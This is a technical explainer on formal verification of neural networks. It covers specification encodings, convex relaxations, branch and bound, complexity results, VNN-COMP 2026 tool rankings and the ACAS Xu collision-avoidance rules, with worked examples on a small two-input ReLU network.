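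With several outputs, the alternatives can depend on each other even when X is a single box. Suppose the running example chooses between three actions: approve, with score f; refuse, with score 2 − f; and refer the application to a clerk, with a constant score of 0.9. The rule is that the network must never choose referral. Approval scores below referral at (0, 0), where f = 0, and refusal scores below it at (1, 0), where f = 2 and 2 − f = 0. But referral could win only if 0.9 ≥ f and 0.9 ≥ 2 − f at the same input. Adding these inequalities gives 1.8 ≥ 2, which is impossible, so the rule holds on the whole square.

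This proof combines the inequalities into one false statement. When the forbidden set is a polytope, the set of possible outputs is convex, and the two sets do not meet, some weighted sum of the inequalities always proves that they do not. The two-box example has no such proof for X as a whole, because its outputs lie on both sides of the gap and their convex hull covers it. The verifier therefore has to treat the boxes separately.

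### Disjunctive normal form

Many requirements mix "and" with "or". Any such combination of linear inequalities can be rewritten in disjunctive normal form, an "or" of several "and"s. Each "and" describes an intersection of half-spaces, so the whole formula describes a union of convex pieces. The rewriting uses the distributive law:

(A or B) and (C or D) = (A and C) or (A and D) or (B and C) or (B and D)

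The result can be much longer than the original. Twenty two-way choices joined by "and" expand into 2^20 pieces, about a million, although many may be empty.

For verification, the normal form of the forbidden set matters more than that of the allowed set. A specification holds exactly when no output falls in any forbidden piece, so the verifier can rule out the pieces one by one, and only the inequalities within a piece must be handled together. VNN-COMP uses this convention. Ladner and colleagues explain that its specification files describe counterexamples, so they express robustness as the statement that some other class wins.

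Flinkow and colleagues mention a requirement that lies between the two cases above. CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, has five classes for people: baby, boy, girl, man and woman. Mistaking a man for a boy is less serious than mistaking him for a bicycle, so a specification might require only that a picture of a man be classified as one of these five. The highest of the five scores must then be at least as high as each of the other 95 scores.

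| Requirement | Allowed outputs | Forbidden outputs |
|---|---|---|
| The class stays c, out of 100 | 1 convex piece with 99 inequalities | 99 pieces with 1 inequality each |
| Class k is never chosen, out of 100 | 99 pieces with 1 inequality each | 1 convex piece with 99 inequalities |
| The class stays in a group of 5, out of 100 | 5 pieces with 95 inequalities each | 95 pieces with 5 inequalities each |

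### Turning a formula into one number

Instead of handling the pieces outside the network, we can build the whole formula into it. Boetius and Leue start from two facts. All the numbers in a list are non-negative exactly when the smallest one is, and at least one is non-negative exactly when the largest one is. If we write every inequality as "some quantity ≥ 0", we can therefore replace "and" with a minimum and "or" with a maximum. A formula in disjunctive normal form becomes

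the maximum over the pieces of (the minimum over the inequalities in that piece) ≥ 0

For the rule about the gap, this number is s = max(0.9 − f, f − 1.1). It equals 0.1 when f = 0.8, which is allowed, and −0.1 when f = 1, which is not. The identity max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + b turns it into

s = ReLU(2 − 2f) + f − 1.1

so one extra ReLU is enough to append the rule to the network. The post-condition of the enlarged network is simply s ≥ 0.

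Suppose we add a further condition, that a clear approval must not depend mainly on x2. The rule is now "f ≤ 0.9, or both f ≥ 1.1 and x1 ≥ 0.5", which becomes

s = max(0.9 − f, min(f − 1.1, x1 − 0.5))

| Input | f | 0.9 − f | f − 1.1 | x1 − 0.5 | s | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.3) | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.6 | −0.3 | 0.4 | holds |
| (0.8, 0.2) | 1.6 | −0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | holds |
| (0.5, 0.2) | 1.0 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0 | −0.1 | broken |
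| (0.3, 0.9) | 1.2 | −0.3 | 0.1 | −0.2 | −0.2 | broken |

The minimum also needs just one ReLU, since min(a, b) = b − ReLU(b − a). The appended layers first compute

m = x1 − 0.5 − ReLU(x1 − f + 0.6)

and then s = ReLU(0.9 − f − m) + m. Because the rule mentions x1, the enlarged network also needs a connection that carries x1 past the original layers.

Boetius and Leue construct these extra layers by hand, rather than training them, so that they express the formula exactly. They prove that the original specification holds if and only if the enlarged network's output is never negative, so the verifier needs to support only one kind of post-condition. Their paper contains no experiments, but VNN-COMP has benchmarks that use similar constructions. In LinearizeNN, for example, a network that steers a taxiing aircraft must stay within a fixed distance of a linear model of its own behaviour. The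 output limits depend on the input, so the designers added a connection that copies the inputs to the output layer and a linear layer that compares them with the network's output.

The running example satisfies a specification of this kind. On the square, f − (1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2) equals half the distance between x1 and x2, so f is never below the linear model and never more than 0.5 above it.

Appending the formula can make a simple proof harder. In box A, f lies between 0 and 0.8, which is enough to prove the gap rule. But if a verifier bounds the two terms of s = ReLU(2 − 2f) + f − 1.1 separately, it gets at least 0.4 for the ReLU and at least 0 for f, which proves only that s ≥ −0.7. A verifier that tracks how both terms depend on f gets a tighter bound. Since 2 − 2f is positive throughout the box, the ReLU leaves it unchanged, so s equals 0.9 − f and is at least 0.1.

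The sign of s shows exactly whether the output satisfies the constraint, but the size of s depends on how we write the inequalities. Multiplying f − 1.1 ≥ 0 by ten changes s without changing the constraint. This is harmless in a proof but matters more when s guides a search. Two years before Boetius and Leue, Bauer-Marquart and colleagues used a similar minimum-and-maximum expression in an optimiser that looks for counterexamples by pushing the value below zero. They then retrained the network on the counterexamples.

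Flinkow and colleagues used such expressions as penalties during training. A minimum has a drawback there, because improving any inequality other than the worst one leaves it unchanged. They compared several replacements for "and" and "or" on the drone's near-path rule. After ordinary training, the network obeyed the rule on 23 percent of random test inputs and on none of the inputs chosen by an attack. Training with minimum and maximum raised these figures to 100 and 83 percent, and DL2, a scheme designed for training, raised them to 100 and 95 percent. Both methods roughly tripled the network's prediction error. These figures come from sampled inputs, so they don't prove that the network always obeys the rule.

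### Nonlinear post-conditions

Some requirements involve squares, products or probabilities, which no finite list of linear inequalities can express exactly. Qin, Dvijotham and colleagues extended verification to many such requirements in *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks* (2019). They write the post-condition as F(x, y) ≤ 0, where y is the network's output for input x. Most earlier work had assumed that F was linear in y.

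Qin and colleagues call a specification convex-relaxable if it meets two conditions. The input set X and a set S that contains the possible outputs must be closed and bounded. An efficient procedure must also exist for constructing a closed, bounded and convex set C that contains every triple (x, y, z) with x in X, y in S and z = F(x, y). The verifier replaces F with C and each activation function with its own relaxation, then finds the largest z that these relaxations allow. Standard methods solve this convex optimisation problem efficiently. The specification holds if the largest z is below zero, and the verifier returns "unknown" if it is above zero.

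A single square shows how the relaxation works. Suppose z = y² and y lies between l and u. The curve never rises above the straight line that joins its endpoints, so the relaxation allows every z with

y² ≤ z ≤ (l + u)·y − l·u

If f lies between 0 and 2, the upper bound on f² is 2f. At f = 1 this bound is 2, but f² is 1. For f between l and u, the largest error is (u − l)²/4, so halving the interval divides it by four.

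The definition excludes very little, because if we can compute any upper and lower bounds for F, a box around all the triples qualifies as C. The practical question is how closely C follows F, which Qin and colleagues tested on three specifications.

A network predicts the next state of a damped pendulum from its current height h, horizontal position and angular velocity ω. Friction removes energy, so the predicted state must not have more energy than the current one. The energy is mgh + ½ml²ω², where m is the mass, l is the length and g is gravitational acceleration. The post-condition is therefore quadratic and involves both the input and the output.

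**Distance between confused labels.** If each wrong class j has a distance d_j from the true class, the expected distance Σ d_j·P_j must not exceed a threshold ε. Here P_j is the probability that the classifier gives to class j, which it computes from the scores with the softmax formula, P_j = e^(y_j) / Σ e^(y_k). Multiplying by the denominator gives the simpler condition

Σ e^(y_j)·(d_j − ε) ≤ 0

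in which each exponential can be relaxed separately, with a straight line above the curve as for the square.

This condition neither implies "the class stays c" nor follows from it. Suppose the true class is cat, dog has distance 0.1, truck has distance 1 and ε = 0.23. Probabilities of 0.6 for cat, 0.1 for dog and 0.3 for truck give an expected distance of 0.31, which violates the condition even though cat is the most probable class. Probabilities of 0.3, 0.65 and 0.05 give 0.115, which satisfies it even though dog is the most probable class.

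A program reads two handwritten digits and adds them, and the expected error in the sum must be at most 1. Mistakes in reading the two digits can cancel, as when the program reads 3 and 7 as 4 and 6. The formula multiplies the probabilities for one digit by those for the other.

Qin and colleagues compared the share of test inputs for which they could prove each specification with an upper limit on the share for which it holds. For the two classifiers, they used attacks to find this limit. For the pendulum, which has only three inputs, they checked a grid of about 239,000 points. A grid can miss violations between its points, so this also gives only an upper limit.

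| Specification | Perturbation radius | Gap between proved share and upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Label distance, CIFAR-10 | up to 6/255 | under 0.9 percentage points |
| Sum of two digits, MNIST | up to 2/255 | under 1.5 points |
| Sum of two digits, MNIST | 6/255 | about 13 points |
| Pendulum energy | 0.02 | about 4 points (70.00 against 73.98 percent) |
| Pendulum energy | 0.06 | about 22 points |

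The relaxation was tight for small perturbations but became looser as the ranges widened, at least for the specifications with products and squares. Qin and colleagues suspected that the products of probabilities caused the large gap for digit sums.

They also compared two pendulum networks with similar test accuracy. The one with the higher proved share followed the simulated pendulum closely over 200 steps and came to rest, while the other kept swinging. The first network had been trained with a penalty for violating energy conservation, which probably explains its better behaviour. Still, the proved share distinguished the two networks when test accuracy did not.

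Current verifiers handle a wider range of nonlinear constraints, often by treating the constraint as part of the network. Shi and colleagues tested this on a benchmark where a network plans power plant output from electricity demand. The post-conditions limit how far the plan can violate physical and engineering constraints, such as power balance at each point of the grid, and they involve sines, products and squares. Their verifier proved 22 of the 23 problems, and an attack found a counterexample to the other. Without splitting the ranges of intermediate values, the verifier proved only 16.

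The benchmark remains in VNN-COMP 2026. Its designers put these calculations inside the network because the specification format has no trigonometric functions. VNN-LIB 2.0, as Roy and colleagues define it, does allow addition, subtraction and multiplication, so a user can write any polynomial constraint directly, such as the pendulum rule. The 2026 competition also included 50 problems from a nonlinear benchmark on adaptive cruise control, which its designers supplied only in VNN-LIB 2.0.

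The label-distance rule contains exponentials of the scores, so it is not linear in them. But if softmax is the network's last layer, the outputs are probabilities, and Σ d_j·P_j ≤ ε is a single linear inequality. The same change makes the digit-sum rule polynomial. Whether a post-condition is linear therefore depends partly on which calculations we include in the network and which we leave in the specification. The verifier still has to bound the exponentials when softmax is part of the network.

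## How a verifier uses convexity, and what stays hard

If a network were linear, a verifier could quickly check any specification with a polytope X and a half-space Y. It would find the input in X that pushes the output furthest out of Y by solving a linear programme, which maximises a linear function subject to linear inequalities. Linear programmes are tractable because they are convex, so a point that no small step can improve is the best point in the whole set. In real networks, the first layer of ReLUs removes this advantage, even when X and Y are convex.

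### How ReLUs break convexity

*Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) gives an example in which a square of inputs, with both coordinates running from −1 to 1, passes through one linear layer and two ReLUs. The ReLUs set negative coordinates to zero, which moves every point that has one onto the axes. The output is a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), plus two line segments that extend along the axes to (2, 0) and (0, 2). The midpoint between (2, 0) and (0, 2) is (1, 1), which no input produces.

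The rest of their network computes |u1 − 1| + |u2 − 1|, where u1 and u2 are the outputs of the two ReLUs. This sum is at least 1 at every point the ReLUs can produce, but it is 0 at (1, 1). Any convex set that contains both spikes also contains (1, 1), so a verifier that encloses each layer's outputs in a convex set cannot prove that the network's output is at least 1.

In the running example, only the upper limit is hard to prove. Finding the lowest value of a convex function such as f is a convex problem, but finding its highest value is not. In larger networks, both limits are usually hard.

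### Replacing each ReLU with a triangle

The standard procedure first finds a range for each ReLU's input. In the running example, x1 + x2 lies between 0 and 2. Because this input is never negative, its ReLU is stable, meaning that it is linear throughout X and needs no approximation. The other ReLU receives b = x1 − x2, which lies between −1 and 1. This ReLU is unstable because it passes some inputs through and sets others to zero.

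For an unstable ReLU whose input b lies between l and u, the verifier replaces the exact equation z = ReLU(b) with three inequalities:

z ≥ 0, z ≥ b, z ≤ u(b − l)/(u − l)

These inequalities describe a triangle, the smallest convex set that contains the ReLU's graph over that range. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) notes that if every unstable ReLU is treated this way, the whole check becomes a small linear programme.

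For the running example, the programme maximises x1 + x2 + z, with both inputs between 0 and 1, z ≥ 0, z ≥ x1 − x2 and z ≤ (x1 − x2 + 1)/2. Its maximum is 2.5, at x1 = x2 = 1 and z = 0.5. The true maximum is 2, because the real ReLU outputs 0 when x1 = x2.

The triangle is loose here because it depends only on b, so its inequalities do not capture the fact that x1 + x2 can reach 2 only when b = 0. Adding the inequality z ≤ 1 − x2, which is valid because x1 is never more than 1, gives f ≤ x1 + x2 + 1 − x2 = 1 + x1 ≤ 2. Relaxations that add inequalities like this, linking a ReLU's output to several of the layer's inputs, are called multi-neuron relaxations.

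They close the gap in this network but not in every network. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman and colleagues, 2019) found in extensive experiments that even the best relaxation that treats ReLUs one at a time left a gap. Mao and colleagues then proved that enclosing a whole layer at once, or any fixed number of consecutive layers, does not eliminate the gap. They also showed that the error of layer-by-layer relaxations can be arbitrarily large.

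### Zonotopes and linear bounds

Solving a linear programme for every bound in a large network takes a long time, so many verifiers use simpler enclosures, such as zonotopes. A zonotope is the set of points you can reach by starting at a centre and adding several directions, each multiplied by its own number between −1 and 1. The input square is a zonotope with x1 = 0.5 + 0.5·e1 and x2 = 0.5 + 0.5·e2, where e1 and e2 are these numbers. A linear layer maps a zonotope exactly to another zonotope. For an unstable ReLU, the verifier adds a new direction to cover the approximation error.

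For b between −1 and 1, ReLU(b) lies between the parallel lines b/2 and b/2 + 1/2. The verifier can therefore write it as b/2 + 0.25 + 0.25·e3, and the output becomes

f = 1.25 + 0.75·e1 + 0.25·e2 + 0.25·e3

Setting all three numbers to −1 or all to 1 gives the range 0 to 2.5, the same as with the triangle. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, work through the same network and get 0 to 3, because their error term is twice as wide as necessary. Their bound is sound, but it is too loose to prove the true claim f ≤ 2.5 and no better than bounding the two ReLUs separately.

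Separate bounds get worse quickly as a network gets deeper. Vorobyov and Ilyushin used them for some of the intermediate layers in networks with 256 neurons per layer. The final bounds changed by up to 5.6 in a four-layer network and by up to 792 in a six-layer one.

The most successful tools use linear bounds. They enclose each unstable ReLU between two lines, then substitute backwards, layer by layer, until they have bounded the output between two linear functions of the input. The dual-norm formula then gives the worst case of these bounds over a norm ball.

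The upper line is the top edge of the triangle. The lower line can be z ≥ α·b for any α between 0 and 1, and the best choice depends on the claim. Suppose we want to prove that f ≥ 2·x1 in the running example. Since f − 2·x1 = x2 − x1 + ReLU(x1 − x2), the lower line gives

f − 2·x1 ≥ (1 − α)(x2 − x1)

Over the square, the right-hand side can be as low as −(1 − α). With α = 0 the bound is −1, which doesn't prove the claim, but with α = 1 it is 0, which does. The α-CROWN method improves these slopes by gradient ascent, much as training improves a network's weights.

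### What a positive or negative answer proves

If every point of the relaxation satisfies the post-condition, the verifier has proved the specification. If some point violates the post-condition, either the specification is false or the relaxation is not tight enough to prove it.

Running the network can sometimes tell these cases apart. Consider the claims f ≤ 2.2, which is true, and f ≤ 1.9, which is false. The triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 2.5, reached at the input (1, 1), so it proves neither claim. The network's real output at that input is 2, which disproves f ≤ 1.9 but does not violate f ≤ 2.2. For f ≤ 2.2, the verifier must therefore answer "unknown" or do more work.

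### Branch and bound

A verifier can prove f ≤ 2.2 by splitting on the sign of x1 − x2. The unstable ReLU is then linear on each half of the square, so no relaxation error remains. The output is 2·x1 on one half and x1 + x2 on the other, and neither exceeds 2.

Branch and bound repeats this step. The verifier computes a bound for all of X, and if the bound is too weak, it splits the problem and computes a bound for each piece. It discards the pieces where it can prove the property and splits the others again. It stops when no pieces are left or when it finds a counterexample. If it splits on ReLUs, it must stop eventually, because the network is linear on each piece once the verifier fixes the sign of every unstable ReLU's input.

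A verifier can also split the inputs. The table shows what happens in the running example when the verifier halves the boxes and uses the triangle each time.

| Piece | Upper bound on f | f ≤ 2.2? |
|---|---|---|
| whole square | 2.5 | unknown |
| x1 ≤ 0.5 | about 1.67 | proved |
| x1 ≥ 0.5 | about 2.33 | unknown |
| x1 ≥ 0.5, x2 ≤ 0.5 | 2 | proved |
| x1 ≥ 0.5, x2 ≥ 0.5 | 2.25 | unknown |
| x1 from 0.5 to 0.75, x2 ≥ 0.5 | about 1.83 | proved |
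| x1 ≥ 0.75, x2 ≥ 0.5 | about 2.17 | proved |

This takes three splits instead of one. Splitting on the ReLU proves the exact claim f ≤ 2 immediately, but halving input boxes would never prove it. Some box always has (1, 1) as a corner and contains points where x1 − x2 is positive and points where it is negative, which keeps its bound slightly above 2. Input splitting can still work well when a network has few inputs and many ReLUs, as the ACAS Xu networks do, with five inputs and 300 ReLUs each.

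A network with k unstable ReLUs has up to 2^k sign patterns. For ACAS Xu, that could mean 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) describes how verifiers tighten their bounds after each split to slow the growth of the search. The order of the splits also matters, because a good choice can remove most of the error at once. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) argues that scalability depends on this order.

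Verifiers also save time by handling many pieces together. Vorobyov and Ilyushin explain that α,β-CROWN, the leading tool, adds the sign conditions to the linear bounds with adjustable multipliers, called β, instead of solving a linear programme for each piece. A graphics processor can then evaluate thousands of pieces in parallel.

### Why the worst case is hard

Complexity theory explains why nobody has found a method that avoids exponential search in every case. A yes-or-no question belongs to the class NP if every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. For ReLU networks with linear constraints, the question "is there a counterexample?" is in NP. The certificate consists of the list of active ReLUs and the output inequality that fails. Once the active ReLUs are fixed, the network is linear, so one linear programme can confirm that a matching input exists.

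Asking whether the specification holds for every input is the same as asking whether a counterexample exists, with the yes and no answers swapped, which places the question in the class co-NP. It is also co-NP-complete, meaning that it is at least as hard as every other question in that class. Complete verifiers such as α,β-CROWN answer this question (*Iterated Narrow Networks*, 2026). In papers that call verification NP-complete, the question is usually whether a counterexample exists.

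The proof of hardness turns logic puzzles into networks. The puzzle is to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause in a list holds, where a clause is an "or" of three variables or their negations. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) gives a compact version with four ReLUs per clause. Each variable becomes an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true). Three of the ReLUs each add 1/3 to the output when their part of the clause is true, and the fourth subtracts the excess when more than one part is true, so a clause contributes 1/3 if it is satisfied and 0 if it is not. Fractional inputs can't produce a higher output than the best true/false assignment, because rounding them to 0 or 1 never lowers the output.

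If the puzzle has m clauses, the output can reach m/3 only if the puzzle has a solution, and otherwise never exceeds (m − 1)/3. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether the output stays at or below (m − 1)/3 could therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

These networks have carefully chosen weights, but verification can stay hard even after random noise is added to every weight. Soltanalian proved that, under a standard assumption, no complete verifier is fast on average over this noise for every starting network. The result still concerns the worst starting network, so it does not show that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

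### Why pairs of inputs stay in the same class

Wurm (2026) shows in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* that deciding whether a ReLU network has either of two relational properties is also co-NP-complete. The first is monotonicity in a chosen input, and the second is a form of fairness in which flipping a protected attribute must not change the decision.

Both properties mention two inputs but begin with a single block of "for all" quantifiers, because "for all x and for all x'" is the same as "for all pairs (x, x')". A verifier can therefore use a product network and link the inputs of its two copies with linear equations. The certificate for a violation lists which ReLUs are active in each copy, and one linear programme is still enough to check it. The values inside the network add no further quantifiers, because the inputs determine them.

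To show that monotonicity is hard to check, Wurm starts with a network g that is zero everywhere if a logic puzzle has no solution and reaches 1 if it has one. Adding an input t between 0 and 1 gives the network ReLU(g(z) − t). If the puzzle has no solution, the output stays zero and never falls as t rises. If it has one, g is positive somewhere, and raising t from 0 lowers the output there. Checking monotonicity in t therefore determines whether the puzzle has a solution.

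Checks in the same complexity class can take different amounts of effort. Two copies of the network have twice as many ReLUs as one, which squares the number of possible sign patterns. Questions that mix "there exists" with "for all", such as whether some hidden trigger forces the same decision on every input, can be harder than anything in co-NP.

### What changes with sigmoid units

A sigmoid unit computes e^x/(e^x + 1), a smooth curve with no linear pieces. Fixing the sign of its input therefore does not make it linear, and a list of active units does not reduce the check to a linear programme. Wurm's results imply that checking monotonicity and attribute-flip fairness for sigmoid networks is at least as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial constraints holds for all real numbers.

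It may even be impossible to write a program that always gives the exact answer. In *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023) studied networks that can combine ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and a logarithmic unit. They proved that an algorithm for verifying all such networks exists exactly when there is an algorithm for deciding statements about real numbers that involve addition, multiplication and the exponential function. Alfred Tarski asked in the 1950s whether the second algorithm exists, and the question was still open in 2023. *Verisig* (2018) shows that reachability for sigmoid networks is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved statement in number theory, is true.

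Allowing a small error tolerance removes this obstacle. Isac and colleagues note that approximate reachability is NP-complete, so it is no harder in this sense than the ReLU case. In practice, verifiers enclose the sigmoid between lines and split its range to tighten them. The error shrinks with every split but never reaches zero, as with the halved boxes above. Verifiers can therefore still prove a claim that holds with some margin, but may never prove one that holds with exact equality.

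### Where the tools stand in 2026

The 2026 VNN-COMP report by Ladner and colleagues ranks 13 tools, up from seven in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The regular track had 3,373 problems across 24 benchmarks, each worth up to 100 points.

| Place | Tool | Score | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 |
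| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 |
| 5 | NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 |

α,β-CROWN also won in 2025. Vibecheck was a newcomer that Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University made in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

SuperSimple, which came ninth, is a useful baseline because it attacks the network and computes linear bounds but never branches. It proved 544 specifications and found 1,007 counterexamples, while α,β-CROWN proved 1,982 and found 1,182. Branching seems to matter far more for proofs than for counterexamples, although the tools also differ in other ways. The next table compares the two tools on most of the regular track.

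| Kind of specification | Problems | α,β-CROWN | SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers, small pixel changes (seven benchmarks) | 903 | 704 | 226 |
| Sentence classifiers, boxes of embeddings | 1,080 | 1,080 | 823 |
| ACAS Xu safety rules | 186 | 186 | 92 |
| Control: stability, safety certificates, closeness to a linear model | 152 | 152 | 21 |
| Database and video-streaming networks: error limits, monotonicity | 194 | 194 | 26 |
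| Power-grid constraints | 69 | 68 | 17 |
| Logic puzzles written as networks | 100 | 100 | 65 |

α,β-CROWN left 209 problems unsolved, and 199 of them were in six of the seven image benchmarks. It solved every ACAS Xu problem within the limit of 116 seconds each, whereas some of the original attempts took days or never finished. It also solved all the logic puzzles, which had up to 100 variables. These come from the same family as the puzzles in the hardness proofs, but worst-case hardness does not make every member of a family hard.

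The image results make ordinary robustness checks look harder than they are, because several designers removed the easy cases. One benchmark used networks trained to be easy to certify, but α,β-CROWN solved only 38 of its 60 problems because the designer had deliberately included many difficult ones. α,β-CROWN ran out of time on about 5 percent of the full set of 60,000 test properties from which those problems came, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each.

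The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The largest network, the image classifier VGG16, has 138 million, and α,β-CROWN solved all 18 of its problems, some of which allowed only one pixel to change. Two small vision transformers, with fewer than 80,000 parameters each, were much harder. α,β-CROWN solved 123 of their 200 problems, all by proving that the property holds.

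Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, but this result calls for caution. The competition counts a claimed proof as correct unless another tool produces a counterexample, and the benchmark's designers had already removed the images for which they could find one. They warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to expose unsound verifiers. ACT also gave ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks.

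The smaller extended track included 50 monotonicity problems about ACAS Xu networks. All 50 properties were false, and four of the five tools that scored on them found a counterexample to each.

Memory also limits network size. Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured a network with 4,096 inputs and one hidden layer of 262,144 neurons. Its main weight matrix takes about 4 gigabytes, but computing linear bounds for the network took almost 27 gigabytes. Dividing the work between two graphics processors halved the memory each one needed. During branch and bound, the adjustable slopes took up more memory than the weights, so dividing only the weights helps less there.

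## Safety rules over a whole operating region

An engineer writes a global safety rule by describing a physical situation with limits on measurable quantities, usually one interval per input, and restricting what the network may do in that situation. ACAS Xu, the aircraft controller, has ten such rules, which the verification competition still uses.

### The ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu is the version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, and it advises horizontal turns. Its designers computed the best advice for each situation in advance and stored it in a lookup table. Katz, Barrett and colleagues explain in *Reluplex* (2017) that this table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, which may be too much for certified aircraft hardware. Researchers therefore trained neural networks to replace it, and these fit in less than 3 megabytes.

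The advice depends on seven quantities. The designers restricted the previous advisory to five fixed values and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation to nine, from 0 to 100 seconds. Each of the 45 combinations has its own network. Every network takes the other five quantities as inputs and outputs a score for each of five advisories: "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3.

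Engineers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, which Katz and colleagues considered insufficient for networks with continuous inputs.

### Two rules in physical units

Rule 1 caps the score for "clear of conflict" at 1,500 when the intruder is distant and much slower than the aircraft. Rule 3 forbids the advice "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead and flying towards the aircraft. Angles are in radians, measured counterclockwise.

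| Input | Full range | Rule 1 | Rule 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to intruder (feet) | 0 to 60,760 | at least 55,947.691 | 1,500 to 1,800 |
| Direction of intruder, relative to own heading | −π to π | any | −0.06 to 0.06 |
| Heading of intruder, relative to own heading | −π to π | any | at least 3.10 |
| Own speed (feet per second) | 100 to 1,200 | at least 1,145 | at least 980 |
| Intruder's speed (feet per second) | 0 to 1,200 | at most 60 | at least 960 |

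In rule 3, the intruder is within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead, and its heading is within about 2.4 degrees of the opposite direction. The two aircraft approach each other at more than 1,900 feet per second, so they will meet or pass in less than a second.

Let y0 be the score for "clear of conflict" and y1 to y4 the other scores. The post-condition of rule 1 is a single half-space, y0 ≤ 1500. Rule 3 excludes a single action, so its forbidden set is the convex one:

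y0 ≤ y1, y0 ≤ y2, y0 ≤ y3 and y0 ≤ y4

### Converting the rules to the network's units

The competition's copies of the networks do not take feet and radians as inputs. Software first subtracts an offset from each measurement and divides the result by a scale. MathWorks' *Explore ACAS Xu Neural Networks*, a tutorial from the company that makes MATLAB, lists the constants. For distance, the offset is 19,791.091 and the scale is 60,261, so 1,500 feet becomes

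(1500 − 19791.091) / 60261 ≈ −0.3035

Both angles have offset 0 and scale 2π. The aircraft's own speed has offset 650 and scale 1,100, and the intruder's speed has offset 600 and scale 1,200. The two pre-conditions become these boxes:

| Input | Rule 1 | Rule 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 0.6 to 0.6799 | −0.3035 to −0.2986 |
| Direction of intruder | −0.5 to 0.5 | −0.0095 to 0.0095 |
| Heading of intruder | −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.4934 to 0.5 |
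| Own speed | 0.45 to 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| Intruder's speed | −0.5 to −0.45 | 0.3 to 0.5 |

The conversion shifts and scales each coordinate separately, so a box is still a box afterwards. The figure of 55,947.691 feet in rule 1 becomes exactly 0.6, so whoever wrote the rule probably chose round numbers in the network's units and then converted them to feet.

The scores are also converted, by subtracting an offset of 7.52 and dividing by a scale of 373.95, so the limit of 1,500 in rule 1 becomes about 3.991. Rule 3 needs no change because all five scores have the same offset and the same positive scale, which preserves their order.

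Rounding can introduce small errors at this step. Pham and Sun print the box for rule 3 to four decimal places, as above. Converted back, the printed distances run from about 1,502 to 1,797 feet, so a proof for that box would leave out two or three feet at each end. DNNV's *Examples*, part of the verification toolkit's documentation, avoids this by writing the limits in physical units and converting them in code.

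A larger error is possible because a second version of the networks takes unnormalised inputs, in feet and radians. If someone gave that version the normalised box for rule 3, the verifier would check distances of about −0.3 feet and might well return a valid proof about them. *The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2025) points out that the competition's specification format does not record which conversion the surrounding software applies.

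### How Reluplex checked the rules

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints. It gives each ReLU one variable for its input and one for its output, and allows their values to temporarily violate the ReLU function while it fixes other constraints. In one example, Katz and colleagues use a network that returns any input between 0 and 1 unchanged, and look for an input whose output is at least 0.5. Reluplex starts with every variable at 0 and raises the output to 0.5. One ReLU then has output 0.5 but input 0, so Reluplex raises its input to 0.5 and adjusts the network's input to match. All the constraints now hold, so Reluplex has found a solution without splitting any ReLU into its two cases.

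In the ACAS Xu experiments, Reluplex split a ReLU only after repairing it five times. Katz and colleagues often found that after splits on about 10 percent of the ReLUs, tighter bounds fixed all the others as active or inactive. They also compared Reluplex with five general-purpose solvers on eight simple queries, with a four-hour limit per query. Reluplex solved all eight, each within 93 seconds, while the best of the other solvers solved three.

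The next table shows the results for all ten rules. The final column combines the competition's 2026 totals with a rule-by-rule check in MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks*.

| Rule | Reluplex, 2017 | Computing time | Current verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, slow intruder: score for "clear of conflict" at most 1,500 | proved on 41 networks, timed out on 4 | 110 hours | holds on 45 |
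| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | proved on 1, refuted on 35 | 23 hours | holds on 6, fails on 39 |
| 3. Intruder ahead and approaching: not "clear of conflict" | proved on 42 | 8 hours | holds on 42, fails on 3 |
| 4. Slower intruder ahead, flying away: not "clear of conflict" | proved on 42 | 3 hours | holds on 42, fails on 3 |
| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left: strong right | proved | 5 hours | holds |
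| 6. Intruder far away: "clear of conflict" | proved | 50 hours | holds |
| 7. Large vertical separation: no strong turn | timed out | not reported | fails |
| 8. Large vertical separation, previously weak left: "clear of conflict" or weak left | refuted | 11 hours | fails |
| 9. Intruder near, previously weak right: strong left | proved | 28 hours | holds |
| 10. Intruder far away, previously strong left: "clear of conflict" | proved | 6 hours | holds |

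Rules 5 to 10 each apply to a single network. In total, Reluplex proved 130 claims and refuted 36 in about ten days of computing, not counting five timeouts.

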